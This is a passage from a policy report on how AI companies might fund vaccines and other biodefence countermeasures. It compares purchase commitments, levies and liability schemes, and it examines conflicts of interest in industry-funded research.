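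One of the 14, Utility Therapeutics, won FDA approval in April 2024 for pivmecillinam, a treatment for urinary tract infections. The fund says this was the first new treatment for these infections to win FDA approval in 20 years. Doctors in Scandinavia had prescribed pivmecillinam for decades, though, so the approval gave Americans another option but did not give the world a new drug. Venatorx has licensed its drug for complicated urinary infections to the Swiss company Basilea, and it was ready for phase 3 in August 2025. The fund could still reach its target by 2030, though that leaves little time for a drug only now entering late trials.

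Utility's sale after the approval shows why investment alone didn't repair the market. In July 2025, the Indian drug maker Alembic bought the whole company, including the approved drug and another in development, at a price that gives other investors little reason to pay for the next antibiotic. Alembic Pharmaceuticals' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025), a stock exchange filing, lists the price as about $12 million, payable in stages as Utility's products meet milestones, plus a share of future profits.

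Henry Skinner, chief executive of the AMR Action Fund, says in the fund's *High post-approval costs, weak returns weigh on antibiotics* that "approval is often where the hardest challenges begin". The company then has to pay for manufacturing, safety monitoring, tracking of resistance, further studies and sales staff. If, to use invented figures, these cost $40 million a year and the company sells 20,000 courses at $1,000 each, it loses $20 million a year on a drug that works. More investment before approval would get a second drug to the same point, where it would lose money too.

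The fund's founders said in 2020 that they were buying time for governments to change how they pay for antibiotics. One such change is a subscription. The government pays the maker the same sum every year to keep an antibiotic available, whether doctors prescribe a lot of it or hardly any. England's health service began paying this way in 2022. In the United States, the PASTEUR Act would create a similar scheme, but Congress has not passed it. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2026, according to a report of a discussion among funders, *What innovative models for financing antimicrobial development?* (Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, 2026).

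Meanwhile, the Access to Medicine Foundation, which compares drug companies' records, found that large companies' pipeline of new antibiotics had shrunk by 35 percent since 2021. Nobody has shown that the fund caused this, and high costs and poor returns are enough to explain it. But a pledge to a shared fund is weaker evidence of extra effort if the donors are cutting their own research at the same time.

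An AI industry fund that bought shares in countermeasure companies would have the same problem. Its investments might produce a licensed vaccine, but the vaccine would still need a buyer.

### How the pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked

An advance market commitment provides the buyer through a binding promise to purchase a product at a set price if somebody develops it and it meets a stated standard. The first large one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it cost far more than those countries could pay and did not cover some of the strains common there.

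Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation announced the $1.5 billion commitment in 2007 and signed the legal agreements in June 2009. It worked in five steps:

1. The donors promised the money on a fixed schedule, and the World Bank guaranteed the payments, so a manufacturer didn't have to trust each donor separately.
2. Experts wrote a standard for the vaccine. Among other things, it had to be suitable for young children and cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified.
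3. A manufacturer with a qualifying vaccine signed a ten-year contract to supply a set number of doses each year for no more than $3.50 each. Gavi and the countries receiving the vaccine paid this basic price.
4. The manufacturer also received part of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it had agreed to supply. The money came as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses.
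5. Poor countries that qualified for Gavi's help applied for the vaccine, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the doses for them.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the target, so each could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. This subsidy of $3.50 a dose doubled the price of about the first 64 million of each company's doses. A company that delivered all 300 million doses over ten years would receive $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. The higher early price helped the manufacturers recover the cost of new factory capacity, while the price cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

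*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reports that manufacturers had developed three vaccines and health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The third vaccine came from the Serum Institute of India, which offered it for $2 a dose. The three economists are not neutral, since they had helped to develop the idea of advance market commitments.

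Critics doubt that the commitment sped up development. European regulators licensed GSK's vaccine in March 2009, three months before the donors signed the legal agreements, and Pfizer's in December. Both companies had begun work years earlier with rich countries in mind. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the money subsidized two companies already selling the vaccines at a profit.

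Defenders reply that the main purpose was to get factories built and doses delivered. Kremer and his colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global average almost five years faster. This is only one comparison, and the two vaccines differed in other ways, including supply problems, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap.

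The commitment is more likely to have helped create the Serum Institute's vaccine, because its maker was aiming at poor countries from the start, but that vaccine also had push funding from the Gates Foundation. The pneumococcal experience is therefore fairly good evidence that a purchase commitment can speed up delivery of a vaccine that is nearly ready, but poor evidence that it can get a new one developed from the beginning.

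### Frontier's carbon-removal purchases

Technology companies borrowed the idea to fund carbon removal. In 2022, Alphabet, Stripe, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey promised to spend $925 million over nine years on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. They buy through Frontier, a wholly owned subsidiary of the payments company Stripe, according to iTnews' *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey partner on carbon removal*. Frontier has no connection with the Frontier Model Forum.

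In June, Frontier raised its total carbon removal purchase commitments to $1.8 billion (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). The new round's buyers include Google and Anthropic, so two leading AI developers already take part in a joint purchase commitment.

Frontier commits most of the money through offtakes, which are legally binding contracts to buy future tons at an agreed price if the supplier delivers them. Younger companies can get a smaller purchase paid in advance, or a research grant if they agree to publish what they learn, so Frontier combines pull funding with some push funding. It also agrees a price with each supplier, whereas the pneumococcal donors set the same terms for every manufacturer.

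By October 2026, the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or about $370 a ton on average, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent. More than two-thirds of those had arrived since November 2025, but Frontier warns that some of the remaining tons under contract may arrive late or never. Under an offtake, the buyers don't pay for tons that never arrive.

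These results are encouraging for anyone trying to start an industry. Frontier counts hundreds of carbon-removal companies now, up from about a dozen in 2022, though other buyers and government policies also contributed. It doesn't expect its members to support the industry forever. New contracts can last eight to ten years, and Frontier will favour projects in places where governments are likely to take over as buyers. If governments don't take over, the suppliers will be in much the same position as the antibiotic companies.

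Voluntary payments are also uneven in the wider carbon-removal market. Microsoft bought roughly 90 percent of all credits sold in 2025, according to CDR.fyi's *Reflecting on Progress*. Such a market can work while its main buyer stays, but a cut to that buyer's budget could ruin many suppliers.

Carbon removal has two advantages that vaccines lack. A company can count the tons it buys towards its own climate target, which gives it a private reason to pay, but an AI company gets no such credit for buying vaccine doses. A ton of carbon dioxide is also the same product whoever removes it, so Frontier could write its contracts without knowing which technology would succeed.

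### What AI companies could promise to buy

A group of AI companies could make a similar promise for a vaccine against a known but neglected disease, such as Marburg virus disease. The contract would have to specify which vaccines qualify, what triggers payment, who holds the money and who gets the doses.

The product standard should describe what the vaccine must do and leave the design open. For example, it might require protection from a single dose, storage in an ordinary refrigerator and approval by a major regulator. Marburg outbreaks are usually too small for a normal phase 3 trial, so the contract should accept animal evidence if the regulator does. Independent experts should judge whether a product qualifies, because the AI companies would save money by rejecting it.

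Approval is the best trigger for payment. If the companies paid only after an outbreak, the manufacturer would have to bet on one happening, which is what deters manufacturers now. Requiring proof of an AI-assisted attack would be even worse, because investigators might take years to find the cause or never find it. The contract could add a larger order that takes effect if the World Health Organization declares an international emergency.

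The amount has to reflect the chance of failure. Suppose a developer still has to spend $300 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. It needs to earn at least $900 million from a successful vaccine to break even on average. If each dose sells for $25 and costs $5 to make, the companies would have to promise to buy 45 million doses, for $1.125 billion. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.)

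The companies could commit to buying fewer doses if they also paid for part of the research. With a $200 million grant, the developer would risk only $100 million of its own and would need an order of 15 million doses, worth $375 million. The companies' expected cost would fall slightly, from $375 million to $325 million, though they would lose the $200 million if the vaccine failed and get fewer doses if it succeeded. This mixture would suit a small developer that can't fund a trial on the promise of a later purchase, as VaxGen couldn't under Project BioShield.

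An outside institution should hold the money, as the World Bank guaranteed the pneumococcal payments. An AI company's own promise might be worth little in eight years, especially if an attack had ruined the company. At 4 percent interest, $822 million in safe bonds would grow to $1.125 billion in that time. Paying in advance also helps with the underpayment problem, because no company can drop out once its rivals have paid. If nobody develops a qualifying vaccine, the money should move to another disease, because returning it would give the companies a reason to hope for failure.

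The companies have no use for millions of doses, so they could assign them to Gavi or to an international stockpile. The contract should state that medical need determines who gets the vaccine, and that the donors' employees and home countries have no special claim. It would also need a plan for replacing expired doses.

### Specifying a product for an unknown threat

Purchase commitments are harder to design for a disease that nobody has seen. A contract for "a vaccine against the next pandemic" is too vague for a developer to know what to make, but a vaccine for a known disease such as Marburg would not work against an engineered virus from another family.

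The companies could promise to buy whatever vaccine regulators authorise once an emergency begins, without specifying the pathogen in advance. This might speed up work during the emergency, as the US order for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine did, but it would do little beforehand. Suppose a successful vaccine would earn $3 billion in profit, the chance of a pandemic is 1 percent a year and a developer has a one-in-six chance of success. The promise is then worth only $5 million a year to that developer, too little to keep a factory ready or pay for many prototypes.

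A more useful contract would pay for the ability to respond to a new virus. The companies could pay a fixed amount each time a developer takes a prototype vaccine for a neglected virus family through a phase 1 trial. Independent assessors can check that result without knowing which virus will appear next.

They could also pay for speed. In an unannounced drill, assessors would give a developer the genetic sequence of a harmless virus and measure how long it took to produce doses fit for a human trial. The developer would earn more for finishing in 30 days than in 60. A drill can't show whether a vaccine would protect people. A developer might also practise for the viruses it expected, so assessors would have to vary the test.

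The companies could combine these payments with an annual fee for the right to buy the first doses in an emergency. At the price the European Union pays for reserved factory capacity, a right to 100 million doses a year would cost up to $53 million a year. Contributions of 0.1 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest annualised revenue would raise more than twice that. The companies would have to keep paying in years without an emergency, and a company that stopped would still benefit from the protection its rivals were buying.

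## Compulsory funding: levies, trust funds and liability

A government can keep companies from underpaying by making every company in an industry contribute. It can charge them in advance through a levy (a compulsory charge whose proceeds go to a stated purpose) or let victims sue them after harm occurs. Britain's gambling levy is the most useful precedent for AI because it replaced voluntary donations, but older American schemes show how such charges last over decades.

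| Scheme | Charge | Who pays | Who spends the money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | 9 cents a barrel until the end of 2025 | Oil refiners and importers | Coast Guard | Clean-up and damage, up to $1.5 billion a spill |
| US Superfund | 18 cents a barrel in 2026, plus taxes on chemicals | Oil and chemical companies | Environmental Protection Agency | Toxic sites whose polluter has vanished or can't pay |
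| US Price-Anderson system | $500 million of insurance per site, plus up to about $166 million per reactor after a large accident | Reactor owners | Insurers, under court supervision | The public's losses, up to about $16 billion |
| US vaccine injury tax | 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented | Vaccine manufacturers | HHS, after a federal court's decision | Injuries from routine vaccines |
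| Britain's gambling levy | 0.1 to 1.1 percent, mostly of revenue after winnings | Licensed gambling companies | Public research and health bodies | Research, prevention and treatment |

### Oil spills and toxic waste

The oil fund lets clean-up begin before anyone has settled who is to blame. The Coast Guard can draw up to $150 million a year from it without a new vote in Congress, and the government then recovers what it can from the company responsible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024, which is plenty for ordinary spills, but the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP and its partners about $67 billion, seven times as much. Those companies could pay directly, so the fund did not run out. A similar spill by a smaller company might have reached the fund's limit for one incident and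 left most of the damage unpaid.

Congress has repeatedly let the oil tax lapse. It expired at the end of 1994 and returned only in 2006, when the fund's balance was just $485 million. It lapsed again for all of 2019, and for a third time on 31 December 2025, though KPMG (2026) notes that Congress may bring it back. Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018) reports that the tax had raised about $500 million a year on average. But by 2024 the fund was earning $362 million a year in interest, more than it had recently been spending, so some people saw no need for further tax. A fund that saves for rare disasters looks too full in quiet years, whereas a countermeasure fund would spend most of its income on trials as the money arrived, so a lapse would do damage much sooner.

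Superfund, which Congress created in 1980, shows how a programme can shrink when its taxes lapse for a long time. It pays to clean up toxic sites when the responsible party cannot be found or can't do the work. Its taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income expired at the end of 1995. The remaining tax money ran out in the early 2000s, and ordinary taxpayers then paid for nearly everything. GAO found in 2015 that the programme's yearly budget, adjusted for inflation, had fallen from about $2 billion to $1.1 billion between 1999 and 2013. The number of sites where clean-up construction was finished each year fell by about 84 percent. Reduced funding was not the only cause, because the remaining sites were often harder to clean up. Congress brought back the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023. The oil tax now has no expiry date.

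### Reactor accidents and vaccine injuries

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover a reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. Each site's owner must now buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes. This gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

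Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no accident has required the shared contributions. The pool of roughly $16 billion would be far too small for a disaster like Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 would cost nearly $190 billion. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about losses above the limit. Reactor owners therefore leave the cost of the worst accidents to the public.

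The vaccine tax funds compensation for harm that is difficult to prove in an individual case. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded with a compensation programme that has operated since 1988. Patients must normally apply to it before suing, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. For injuries on an official list, they usually don't have to prove the cause either, if symptoms began within a set time. Claims can take years, but by 2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion and still had a large surplus.

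The tax on each vaccine originally depended on how much injury officials expected it to cause. The tax was $4.56 on a dose of the combination vaccine with the whooping cough component and 6 cents on a dose without it. Congress replaced these rates with the flat charge in 1997, even though there were records of millions of vaccinations on which to base them.

General taxpayers fund the separate federal scheme for injuries from emergency countermeasures, which has compensated very few applicants. A levy on AI developers could help pay for a more generous scheme, and so make it easier to justify protecting countermeasure manufacturers from lawsuits.

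### Why gambling donations were not enough

Before the levy, British gambling companies had to make a yearly donation as a condition of their licences, but the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, could not set the amount. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that funded treatment, research and public campaigns.

In 2019, after meetings with a government minister, the five largest gambling companies promised to raise their donations from 0.1 to 1 percent over four years. The industry's total donations rose from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. Ministers had been able to impose a levy under the Gambling Act since 2005, which may have encouraged the companies to give more.

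The extra money did not create trust. NHS England had been accepting £1.2 million a year from the industry for specialist clinics, but refused it from April 2022 because the industry gave it voluntarily. Researchers and public health groups had long complained about this dependence on voluntary industry money. The UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) also found that many companies were not paying their fair share, while the four largest (five before a merger) supplied the vast majority of donations.

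The industry's trade association offered to extend the donations to all its members, who make up 90 percent of the industry, with online companies paying 1 percent and casinos 0.4 percent. The government turned this down and proposed a levy at the same two rates, which it later raised slightly. The rates differed little, so ministers' reasons for preferring a levy were that every company would pay, charities would know how much money was coming, and somebody other than the industry would decide how to spend it.

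AI companies' donations to biodefence are now at a similar stage to gambling companies' donations in 2019. They are growing, they come from a few large companies, and the donors mostly decide where the money goes. A health agency that cares about its independence might one day refuse them too.

### The gambling levy's first year

The levy rates depend on the kind of gambling. For most licences, the charge is a percentage of gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win:

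- 1.1 percent for online gambling and gambling software;
- 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops;
- 0.2 percent for bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers;
- 0.1 percent for family arcades, pool betting and the makers of gambling machines.

Charity lotteries pay 0.1 percent of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery and anybody who would owe less than £10 are exempt.

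Online companies pay more partly because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling, and partly because casinos and betting shops cost more to run. The government rejected a pure polluter-pays charge. It didn't have enough evidence to calculate the cost of gambling harm, so it looked at what comparable health services cost and aimed to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. New Zealand adjusts each sector's rate according to how many people seek treatment for harm from that sector's gambling. Nobody has comparable data for AI-assisted attacks, so a first levy on AI developers would also have to start from the cost of the programme it funded.

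The British levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, a minister told Parliament (Murray, 2025). About 83 percent came from online and other remote gambling, according to Murray's written answer *Gambling* (2025). Half the money is for treatment, 30 percent for prevention and 20 percent for research.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, now commissions most of the levy-funded research. Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025–26. The Gambling Commission also commissions a small amount of research to help it regulate. NHS England took over treatment in England on 1 April 2026, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, commissions prevention there. The Scottish and Welsh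 governments have their own shares for treatment and prevention. A board of officials oversees the system, and the government plans to review it by 2030.

GambleAware was due to hand over its work to the new funders by April 2026, but decisions about the new grants came so late that some charities faced a gap in funding. The government quickly set up a fund offering them up to three months of grants (Civil Society, 2026, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*). SBC News (2026) noted that OHID had little experience of gambling and that NHS England was being reorganised while it took on the new work. OHID awarded its first prevention grants, worth £25.4 million, in April and added seven more groups in November, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*).

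Researchers also found that public control had not entirely excluded the industry. UKRI invited bids for a £10 million research centre, required applicants to find partners outside universities, and listed industry as an option. Critics said this defeated the purpose of the levy (Times Higher Education, *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*). UKRI replied that any work with industry had to be demonstrably independent. It now describes the resulting centre as free from industry involvement.

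These are mostly problems of preparation. A three-month gap in funding would damage a vaccine trial more than an awareness campaign, so a government replacing AI companies' donations with a levy should have the new funder making grants before the donations stop. It is too early to say whether the gambling levy has reduced harm. Ministers promised the first annual report on its spending for summer 2026.

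### What a lawsuit can and can't recover

Liability requires a company to pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate the company's share of the risk in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the victims have to trace the harm to the company.

Both problems fit into one formula:

expected damages = *p* × *q* × the smaller of *L* and *A*

Here *p* is the chance of an attack that the developer's model makes possible, *q* is the chance that victims can prove the connection, *L* is the loss and *A* is what the developer can pay. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the developer can pay $100 billion and that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 each year.

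| Loss from the attack | Expected harm per year | Expected damages if proof is certain | Expected damages if one case in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| $50 trillion (about the cost of COVID-19) | $5 billion | $10 million | $2 million |

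Suppose a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the risk of the $1 trillion attack. It would save the public $50 million a year on average but reduce the developer's expected damages by at most $5 million a year. A developer that considered only its liability would not pay for the safeguard.

Even the richest developers could not cover the cost of a pandemic. At its share price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 3 percent of the cost of COVID-19. Most of that value would disappear if investors learned that Claude had helped to start a pandemic.

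Proof may be the bigger obstacle, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than the model, caused the deaths. American courts sometimes reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that had published warnings about biological misuse would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But the victims would still have to show that the model made a difference.

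### Weil's plan for punitive damages and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes changes to liability law that would make developers pay more of the expected cost of a catastrophe. He would require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. He would also apply strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness, and make punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' losses) easier to win.

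The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to solve the problem in the table, which he also describes in Noema. When a model causes a smaller accident, the court would add a payment for the much larger disaster that the same conduct might have caused, so the money is collected before such a disaster happens.

For example, suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer can pay only $100 billion of it. The expected loss that nobody could recover is $99 million. If the release also has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $9.9 billion per accident would make the developer bear that $99 million on average. The developer could afford this, and it would have reason to spend much more on safety. (These figures are invented.)

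The scheme depends on smaller accidents to punish, so it is weaker for biological weapons than for harms that often occur on a small scale. Chatbots cause plenty of minor harm, but AI-assisted biological attacks that injure a few people and leave good evidence may be extremely rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would require punitive damages of $990 billion, almost ten times what the developer could pay.

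Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of the large one. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the plan. He would base punitive damages mainly on harms that companies can reduce only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. A court would need to know a great deal about AI systems to identify those harms.

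Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have a broader objection. They see liability as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly, and doubt that it can do much more. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say. He has kept to that position, and by 2026 was proposing insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

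An advantage of compulsory insurance over lawsuits is that the developer pays a premium every year. An insurer that expected to pay claims would want to inspect the safeguards and could charge less for better ones. But no insurer could cover trillions of dollars in losses, and the premium reflects only losses up to the policy's limit. If the limit is $10 billion and the annual chance of an attack that reaches it is 1 in 10,000, the expected payout is $1 million a year, however far the losses exceed the limit.

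Liability could fund countermeasures only indirectly. Damages normally go to victims, and they are paid after the outbreak, too late to fund a vaccine for it. Weil proposes putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The fund could in principle support vaccine research, but it would have no money until a court awarded such damages. An insurer might pay for a vaccine to reduce its own claims, but it would have the same reason as any AI company to let a rival pay instead.

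### Proposals to charge AI developers

Recent proposals to tax AI companies are mostly about jobs. In a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that might take 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. That September, US Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund in a policy roadmap rather than a bill. AI companies would contribute to the fund, which would support worker training and infrastructure. Neither proposal sets money aside for countermeasures, and neither does Weil's safety fund.

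Biosecurity proposals tend to regulate developers without charging them. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends licensed auditors for frontier models, compulsory DNA-synthesis screening, and mRNA vaccine factories built through government partnerships with companies. Its main recommendations do not include a levy to pay for any of this. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the US government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The newspaper's account doesn't mention a charge on developers either.

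President Trump has rejected new federal AI regulations, so a compulsory charge looks unlikely in the United States for now. Based on the British experience, a smaller first step could be for a legislature to create the power to impose a levy but leave it unused while donations are adequate. Companies would then know that they might face a levy if they stopped giving.

### Who would escape a levy

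Oil spills and reactor accidents usually have an obvious source, so the government can charge the industry in advance and recover the remaining costs from the company responsible. That recovery might be impossible after an AI-assisted attack. A levy that pays for preparation avoids the problem because nobody has to trace a particular attack to a particular model. Similarly, casinos pay a gambling levy towards treatment without anyone proving that they caused a particular person's addiction.

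A company might try to avoid a levy by moving abroad. The gambling levy at first gave companies more reason to do so, because those with remote gambling equipment in Britain or a gambling software licence had to include global income from those activities. After a review, the Gambling Commission decided to count only revenue from customers physically in Great Britain. An AI levy should follow the revised rule and apply to sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer has its offices and data centres. A company that moved would then still owe the levy unless it gave up those customers. Few would abandon a large market over 1 percent of sales, though a small country would have less bargaining power.

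Levies are harder to collect on open-weight models. The gambling levy reaches software suppliers as well as the companies that take the bets, and an AI levy could likewise charge cloud companies that sell access to open-weight models. It would still miss anybody who downloads a model and runs it privately, and a foreign developer that gives its model away may have no sales in the country to levy. Suing that developer would be no easier if it had no assets in the country.

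The oil fund has a similar gap. In 2011 the US tax authority decided that crude from oil sands was exempt from the tax, but the fund can still pay to clean it up. Oil companies that pay the tax therefore help to cover spills by companies that don't. A countermeasure fund would be unfair in the same way, because doctors can't make vaccination depend on which model an attacker used.

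## Conflicts of interest and how to contain them

AI companies give most of their biodefence money voluntarily, so they can choose whom to support and when to stop. Some recipients also test AI models for biological risk or advise governments on regulating them. A donor can influence these recipients without asking for anything, because they know who might renew their grants. Drug and tobacco companies have paid for research on their own products for decades, and the results show how much a funder can influence research.

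### Where an AI company's interests conflict

OpenAI has invested in Red Queen Bio and Valthos, which will find more customers if governments believe that AI-assisted attacks are close. A high estimate of the threat can therefore help companies that OpenAI partly owns to sell their products. It may also strengthen the case for restricting open-weight rivals. But shortly before a release, OpenAI gains from a low estimate, because a high one can mean expensive safeguards or a delay. Since an AI company might want a threat to look bigger or smaller depending on what it is selling or releasing at the time, readers may not know which way to adjust its assessments. They do know with a drug trial, because the company running it nearly always wants it to succeed.

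The people an AI company funds may also judge its models. Few scientists understand both virology and AI, so the same people tend to receive grants, test models and advise officials. A similar conflict arose in car regulation. *Science*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), appointed at least two science advisers who had received industry money for research. The agency drew on that research to argue for weaker greenhouse gas rules for cars.

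A company can also cite its spending on defences to justify releasing a model or opposing a law. This conflict remains even if every scientist who takes the money behaves perfectly, because the company decides what to say publicly about the grant.

Donated credits draw researchers towards questions that a language model can help with. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, will use OpenAI's credits to tag information in its project on sharing AI risks across borders, according to Scientific American. That is a sensible use, but a laboratory with more credits than cash may neglect animal studies that matter more to patients. After some years, officials could conclude that AI is the best tool for biodefence because few people had the money to try anything else.

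Threat mapping creates a conflict over secrecy. Red Queen Bio plans to map threats, and SecureBio will search its own detection system for gaps that an attacker might exploit, partly with outside consultants. Defenders need lists of such weaknesses, but a leaked list would help an attacker. A company that holds one privately could also keep quiet about a finding that would delay its next model. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (Egilman, Bird and Lee, 2014) describes an extreme case, in which the public learned that asbestos and silica were dangerous several decades after the industry did, largely because of the interests of the insurer MetLife and of asbestos companies. Publication is the usual remedy for this kind of secrecy, but nobody should publish a list of weaknesses in biodefence, so a government body with the right security clearance would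 have to read it instead.

### How funding changes research findings

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

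| Outcome | Ratio | Plausible range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product appears effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and his colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The result for harms rests on four papers, and the effect could be in either direction.

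Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and did better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received the product, so careless methods don't explain the difference. Some sponsors may have tested better products. But a sponsor can also, without breaking any rule, compare its drug with a weak rival or measure the outcome most likely to look good. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial* (2017) lists selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions among the other ways to favor a sponsor's product.

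Sometimes the sponsor can stop publication altogether. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023) describes an example that Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, gave at a workshop. A researcher at her university had found that a generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version, Synthroid. The paper was about to appear in a respected journal when its authors had to withdraw it because their contract gave the sponsor final approval. It was eventually published. The University of California now bans such contracts, but not every university does.

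The American tobacco industry influenced a whole field without interfering in most individual studies. Cigarette companies set up a research committee in 1954, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave scientists close to $300 million over four decades. Respected scientists chose most of the projects, and many grants paid for good work on genetics and the basic biology of cancer, but few funded research on whether smoking made people ill. Company lawyers chose a separate group of "special projects", some of which helped the industry defend itself in court.

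In a survey published in 1991, K. Michael Cummings and colleagues found that more than nine in ten of the Council for Tobacco Research grant holders who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The tobacco companies could tell the public that research was continuing while paying honest scientists to study something else. The Council closed only after the industry's legal settlement with US states in 1998.

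Funding had a much larger effect on reviews of other people's research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the harm from passive smoking. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 31 of them, and 29 of those (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). Differences in article quality didn't account for the gap, though the industry had probably sought out authors who already agreed with it.

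Drug reviews show a smaller effect in the same direction. In *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues set out to compare systematic reviews by authors with and without financial conflicts. The full 2019 Cochrane review found that authors with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as those without.

### What carries over to vaccines and to threat assessments

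An AI company that pays for a vaccine trial has less reason than a drug company to exaggerate the results, unless it owns shares in the manufacturer. The FDA also examines the data and can refuse a licence. Regulation doesn't remove the bias completely, because drug companies faced regulators too and their studies still reported more favourable results than studies funded by others. The FDA's Animal Rule also leaves more room for judgement, because it relies on animal studies in which the choice of species and dose matters a great deal. Still, a useless vaccine would have to pass review by several people who don't work for the funder.

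The risk in countermeasure funding is that funders will leave important research undone. The Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette companies funded, illustrates this risk because much of the work it supported didn't address the harms of smoking. Regulators can't correct for this, because they can reject a bad vaccine but have no say over a funder's decision not to test a better one.

No regulator licenses a threat assessment. The people who write one decide what kind of attacker to imagine, which model to test, whether the safeguards are on, and what score should cause alarm. They often have to withhold the details, so other scientists can't repeat the work. Reflection's small trial found that its own Beam model gave no material help. That finding may be right, but it was also the most convenient one for Reflection. Industry also provided some of the money for the larger laboratory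 trial of novices, but the researchers kept control of the design.

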